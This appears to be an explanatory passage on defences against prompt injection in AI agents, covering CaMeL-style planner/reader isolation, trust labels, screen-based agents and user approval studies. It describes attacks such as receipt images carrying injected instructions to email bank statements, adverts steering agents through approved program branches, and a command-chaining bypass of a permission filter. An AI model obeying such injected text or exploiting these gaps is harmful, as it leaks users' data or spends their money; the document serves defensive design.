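The filters in the AdaptiveVPI tests had to detect an attack to stop it, and attackers got past them with notices that looked harmless. Other defences are built on the assumption that some attacks will fool the model, and they limit what the agent can do when that happens.

### Is a low success rate enough?

David C thinks developers may never fully fix prompt injection. He calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program with wide access that someone with less access tricks into acting for them. Developers can usually fix an ordinary program by making it check whose request it is following. A model can't check this reliably, because the user's request and the attacker's material reach it in one stream of tokens. Images can mix legitimate content and an attacker's text even more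 closely, since one patch of a receipt image may contain part of the total and part of the attacker's sentence.

He therefore advises developers to restrict the agent's actions with ordinary software. If an organisation can't tolerate the remaining risk, he suggests that a language model may be the wrong tool.

The opposing view is that a model doesn't need a firm boundary if training makes failures rare enough. The best figures for this view come from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The firm that recorded no successful injections against Auto Mode also tried the same attacks with permission checks and other added safeguards turned off. Only 0.09% of attempts on Anthropic's latest models succeeded. In some tasks, the models operated a browser through screenshots.

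But 19.03% of the same attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol when it had similar freedom, so not every leading model is this robust. The firm tuned the attacks on an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, so an attacker who tuned them on the newest models would probably do better.

Whether one failure in 1,100 is acceptable depends on how much harm a failure can do. That rate may be fine for an agent that can only file expenses, but not for one that can empty a bank account, especially if an attacker can send the same picture to thousands of people.

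### CaMeL, step by step

The best-known design that assumes the model will be fooled is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025. It builds on Simon Willison's 2023 proposal to divide an agent's work between two models. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe the main parts:

1. The planner, a model that sees the user's request but no untrusted material, writes a short program for the whole task in a restricted form of Python.
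2. The reader, a second model, examines the untrusted material. It has no tools and can only return the kind of value the program asks for, such as a number or a date.
3. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It labels every value with its source and with the people who may read it.
4. Before each tool call, a policy written by a developer checks the call, its arguments and their labels, and allows or denies it.

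Suppose the user asks the agent to file a receipt as an expense, and a line on the receipt tells the agent to email the user's bank statement to a stranger. The planner might write:

```
receipt = open_image("receipt.png")
amount = ask_reader(receipt, "total paid", Number)
date = ask_reader(receipt, "date of purchase", Date)
file_expense(amount, date)
```

The line may completely mislead the reader, but the reader can only return a number and a date. The program contains no email call, and the reader cannot add one.

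The case is harder if the user does want to send the statement. Suppose the user is seeking a refund and asks the agent to email the statement, as proof of payment, to the shop's address on the receipt:

```
address = ask_reader(receipt, "shop's email address", EmailAddress)
statement = get_bank_statement("November")
send_email(to=address, attachment=statement)
```

If the reader returns the stranger's address, the program is still the right one but an argument is wrong. The labels are there to catch this. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, explain how labels work in FIDES, a similar system from Microsoft. When software computes a value z from two others, x and y, it sets

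trusted(z) = trusted(x) and trusted(y)

readers(z) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

One untrusted ingredient therefore makes the result untrusted, and only people who may read both ingredients may read the result. A tool that sends data out may run if either of two conditions holds:

- the decision to send and the recipient's address both come from trusted sources, or
- every recipient is among the permitted readers of the data.

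The refund email fails both tests. The planner decided to send it, but the address came from the receipt, and only the user may read the statement. The runtime blocks the call or asks the user about it. It would do the same if the receipt were genuine and the address belonged to the shop, because the labels record where the address came from, not whether it is correct.

### What the guarantee covers

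A design like CaMeL guarantees that untrusted content can't add a tool call to the program or change the order of the calls. The guarantee covers adversarial perturbations, instructions printed in the image and text that appears when the image is downscaled, because it doesn't depend on the model that reads the image resisting them.

It doesn't guarantee that the reader's values are correct. If an altered receipt makes the reader return $4,250 instead of $42.50, the program files a claim for $4,250. A policy could refuse any amount that came from an untrusted image, but then the agent couldn't file any receipts. A spending limit would reduce the damage but wouldn't detect the false amount.

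The guarantee also depends on assumptions about the rest of the system. Kolluri and colleagues treat the user, the planner and the tools as trustworthy, so the guarantee doesn't cover malicious tool descriptions or the model's own mistakes. In systems such as CaMeL, where developers write a separate policy for each tool, the guarantee depends on those policies being correct and complete (*SPA*, 2026), so one missing rule could let an attack through.

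CaMeL checks each call only when the program reaches it. Nikolaou and colleagues add a check of the whole program before anything runs. This check can enforce rules about the task as a whole, such as requiring a certain approval before a certain action. When a program breaks a rule, the checker finds a sequence of steps that would lead to the violation and returns the program to the planner for repair. The checker simplifies loops, so it sometimes rejects a safe program.

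### The cost in completed tasks

Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova (2026), in *Language-Based Agent Control*, measured how these restrictions affect task completion with recent models. They compared CaMeL with their own system, ELBA, on 21 office-chat tasks from AgentDojo, a text-only benchmark. In ELBA, a model that reads untrusted data may still use tools, but only with the access that the data's source would have. The table shows how many tasks each system completed when there was no attack.

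| Model | CaMeL, no policies | CaMeL with policies | ELBA, no policies | ELBA with policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 15 | 5 | 18 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 16 | 6 | 16 | 9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 17 | 5 | 16 | 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 13 | 4 | 14 | 8 |

With the policies in place, CaMeL completed about two-thirds fewer tasks. The task set is small, and the loss may be unusually large here, since Kolluri and colleagues put the loss at up to 30% in earlier AgentDojo tests of such systems.

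The same experiment gives some support to those who favour training. AgentDojo's ordinary attacks failed on every model even without policies, so in this test the policies prevented no attacks and kept agents from completing many useful tasks. Zhou and colleagues answer that attacks will improve. To simulate better attacks, they changed ELBA so that a model had to carry out any injected instruction it received. Without policies, 114 to 310 of the 735 attacks succeeded, depending on the model. With policies, none succeeded, but the agents completed only 40% to 48% of their users' tasks, compared with 67% to 76% without policies.

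Kolluri and colleagues think the usual comparison is unfair to systems with labels, because many real agents ask for approval before every consequential action. They therefore counted how many tasks an agent could finish without asking anyone. With OpenAI's o3-mini, an ordinary agent finished 24.3% of AgentDojo tasks this way, and FIDES, which uses labels, finished 50.1%. Their own system, Prudentia, reached 59.1% by telling the planner about the labels and policies so that it could avoid steps that would need approval.

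### Why screens are harder

A policy can check a call such as `send_email` because the call has a fixed meaning. But a computer-use agent mostly clicks at coordinates, and the same click might open a menu, delete a file or pay a bill, depending on what is on the screen. The agent also normally looks at the screen after each action to choose the next one, but CaMeL doesn't let its planner see the screen.

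In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), the planner writes a program in advance with a branch for each situation it can foresee, such as a cookie banner or a browser that is already open. As the program runs, the reader describes what is on the screen, and another isolated model answers a yes-or-no question about that description to select the branch. These programs averaged 213 lines and 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and 4 branches for AgentDojo.

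The researchers report that the isolated agent keeps up to 57% of a leading agent's performance, but that figure allows five attempts at each task. They tested 109 tasks that an unrestricted Claude Sonnet 4.5 agent could do. The isolated version completed 31 (28%) on its first attempt and 62 (57%) within five. A user can't simply run a task five times and keep the best result, particularly if the task sends emails or spends money.

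An attacker can also exploit the branches in an approved program, which Foerster and colleagues call branch steering. In one demonstration, an advert imitated a cookie banner. The program already contained a step for dealing with cookie banners, so the agent clicked the advert and went to the attacker's site without departing from the program. The team added a second model to check the reader's answers, but adverts with computed pixel changes still got past it, even when it was set so strictly that it raised many false alarms.

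### Letting the planner see part of the screen

Two systems from October 2026 recover much of the lost performance by giving the planner a censored screenshot. The first is SA-CUA, from *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (Seip, Markovinović and Hein, 2026). It hides the whole screen by default and reveals only regions that outsiders can't change, such as toolbars and a site's own labels. It finds these regions by applying fixed rules to the accessibility tree, a structured description of the interface that screen readers also use. If the rules miss a safe region, that region stays hidden, which may deprive the planner of useful information but doesn't expose it to an attack.

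The planner can ask an isolated reader about the hidden regions, but it can't see the answer or use it in a consequential action until software has independently confirmed it. If a forum post recommends a software package, for example, the planner first lists the packages that would suit the task, without seeing the post, and the checking software accepts the reader's answer only if it is on that list. An attacker can make the check fail but can't get an arbitrary value through it. For the receipt, a similar check might compare the total with the user's card transactions.

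In one test with the open-weight model Qwen3.8-27B, SA-CUA completed 86.2% of tasks, compared with 18.5% for the design by Foerster and colleagues, and no attack succeeded. The user has to list trusted sites and contacts beforehand, and the system offers no protection if an attacker takes over one of them.

The second system, Secure-CUA (Choudhary, Christodorescu and colleagues, 2026), writes a small program before each action instead of one for the whole task. In one example, a shop owner asks the agent to copy a customer's review into a product's description field, but the review contains an instruction to paste it into the title field. The program sets the action and the field before any model reads the review, so the review can supply only the text to paste. The system then finds the field on a screenshot with the untrusted regions hidden, so a misleading advert can't redirect the click.

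Secure-CUA completed an average of 53.55% of 400 web tasks with Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash. An unprotected agent completed 55.12%, and the design by Foerster and colleagues completed 13.17%. Secure-CUA's loss of 1.57 percentage points is the smallest reported for any of these systems, but Choudhary and colleagues measured it without attacks. They base their claim that Secure-CUA is secure on a proof, which assumes that the software has correctly marked everything an attacker controls.

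*What It Is, Not What It Says* (2026) describes a browser agent that sees one page element at a time, so an element's text can affect the agent's decision about that element but not about its neighbours. Injected text can still influence which part of the page the agent examines.

Isolation probably can't prevent attacks like WebMirage's, because some model still has to compare the sellers' pictures, and its answer has to affect the purchase.

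### Simpler limits

Developers can get some of this protection without a special architecture. An expenses assistant could have its own account that can draft claims but not submit them, read one folder of receipts instead of the whole mailbox, and connect only to the expense system. These limits hold whatever the model outputs, as the list of approved websites did in the Silent Egress tests. Signed payment mandates limit purchases in the same way.

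The account matters because a valid login may let an agent into a system without establishing what it is authorised to do there, as OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) explains. David C recommends a rule from an online discussion involving Willison, under which a model's privileges drop to those of whoever wrote what it is reading. An agent reading a stranger's receipt could then do only what the stranger could do. Taken literally, the rule would also stop the agent from filing the expense, so a developer would need a separate program to take the amount and file it, a design close to CaMeL.

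Simple limits can have gaps. A sandbox confines a program to certain files and connections, but if it allows email, an injected prompt may still leak data in a plausible message, as *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out. Rules that block commands by their wording are also fragile. Zhou and colleagues describe a fault in Claude Code in March 2026 that let forbidden commands through when they followed a permitted one on the same line. Stricter sandboxes also take work to maintain because each new capability needs its own configuration, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*.

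Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) recommends that, until models can reliably detect and refuse injections, an agent should have at most two of three properties in any session: it processes untrusted input, it can reach private data or sensitive systems, and it can change things or communicate with the outside. An agent that needs all three should have supervision, such as a person who approves its actions. The table applies the rule to the receipt assistant.

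| Property removed | How the assistant would work | What a malicious receipt could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Untrusted input | It accepts receipts only from suppliers the company trusts | Nothing, unless an attacker tampers with a trusted supplier's files |
| Private data and sensitive systems | It reads any receipt in an isolated workspace, without access to email, bank or company accounts | Put false figures in the workspace or send junk to outsiders |
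| Changing things or communicating | It reads receipts and email, but a person submits each claim | Put a false amount in the draft |

The rule covers unwanted purchases as well as data theft if an account that can spend money counts as a sensitive system. It still permits some risky sequences. For example, Meta allows an agent to browse the web and then open internal data if it loses the ability to communicate externally when it opens the data. An instruction from a web page could still distort what the agent tells the user, which Meta treats as a less serious outcome.

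### Whether people notice a bad request

Many of these designs prompt the user for approval when the software can't determine whether to allow an action. That helps only if approval is switched on and the user reads the request. In the Gemini CLI demonstration, approval wasn't switched on for the Zapier connector.

Anthropic tested user approval with 1,053 paid testers who thought they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through, the software replaced one ordinary permission prompt with one for a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts.

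The testers weren't working on their own code, so they had less to lose than real users, and Anthropic published the result to justify replacing manual approval with an automatic check. But the company's figures from actual use are consistent with it. Users approve 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts turned off.

Most ordinary approval prompts are for harmless actions, so a high approval rate doesn't by itself prove carelessness. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit or fatigue rather than growing trust. This matters for products that learn from past approvals what to allow in future. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) reviews 290 incident reports involving agents and files. In 80 of them, users had allowed actions automatically, and in 31,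 prompts didn't explain what a command would do.

An approval prompt is more useful when it shows more than the step being approved. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, give the example of a user who asks an agent to send an auditor only the totals from some invoices. An injected instruction makes the agent copy the full invoice rows into a file called report.csv, and the agent then asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so a prompt that shows only this step gives the user no reason to refuse.

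The researchers asked 80 volunteers to make 12 decisions each, using one of four kinds of prompt.

| What the volunteer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The details, the user's original restriction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
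| The same facts, with their combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Stating the combined effect seemed to help further, but the study was too small to rule out chance. Even with the best prompt, people approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests. Half of the requests they saw were unsafe, and someone who sees one unsafe request among hundreds of safe ones would probably do worse, which may partly explain why Anthropic's testers caught so few.

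Users may also fail to notice an attack that never triggers an approval prompt. In *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), 303 people worked with agents that an attacker had compromised, for example through a hidden note in a job applicant's CV. Only 8.6% noticed the deception. Warnings in the study worked best when they interrupted the task and were easy to check.

Asking users for approval less often may help more than rewording the request. Anthropic found that users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes but only 3% of individual permission requests. Some of those users probably wanted a different approach, but they were at least reading the plans. Kolluri and colleagues let the user approve a piece of untrusted data once instead of approving every action based on it. For an emailed list of ten jobs, the user makes one decision instead of ten.

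This shortcut is riskier with pictures than with emails. Users can read an email before approving it, but they may not notice an instruction in the image of a receipt, because it can be too faint to see or appear only when the software shrinks the image. It would be safer to show the user the amount and date that the reader extracted, and to leave the picture marked as untrusted.
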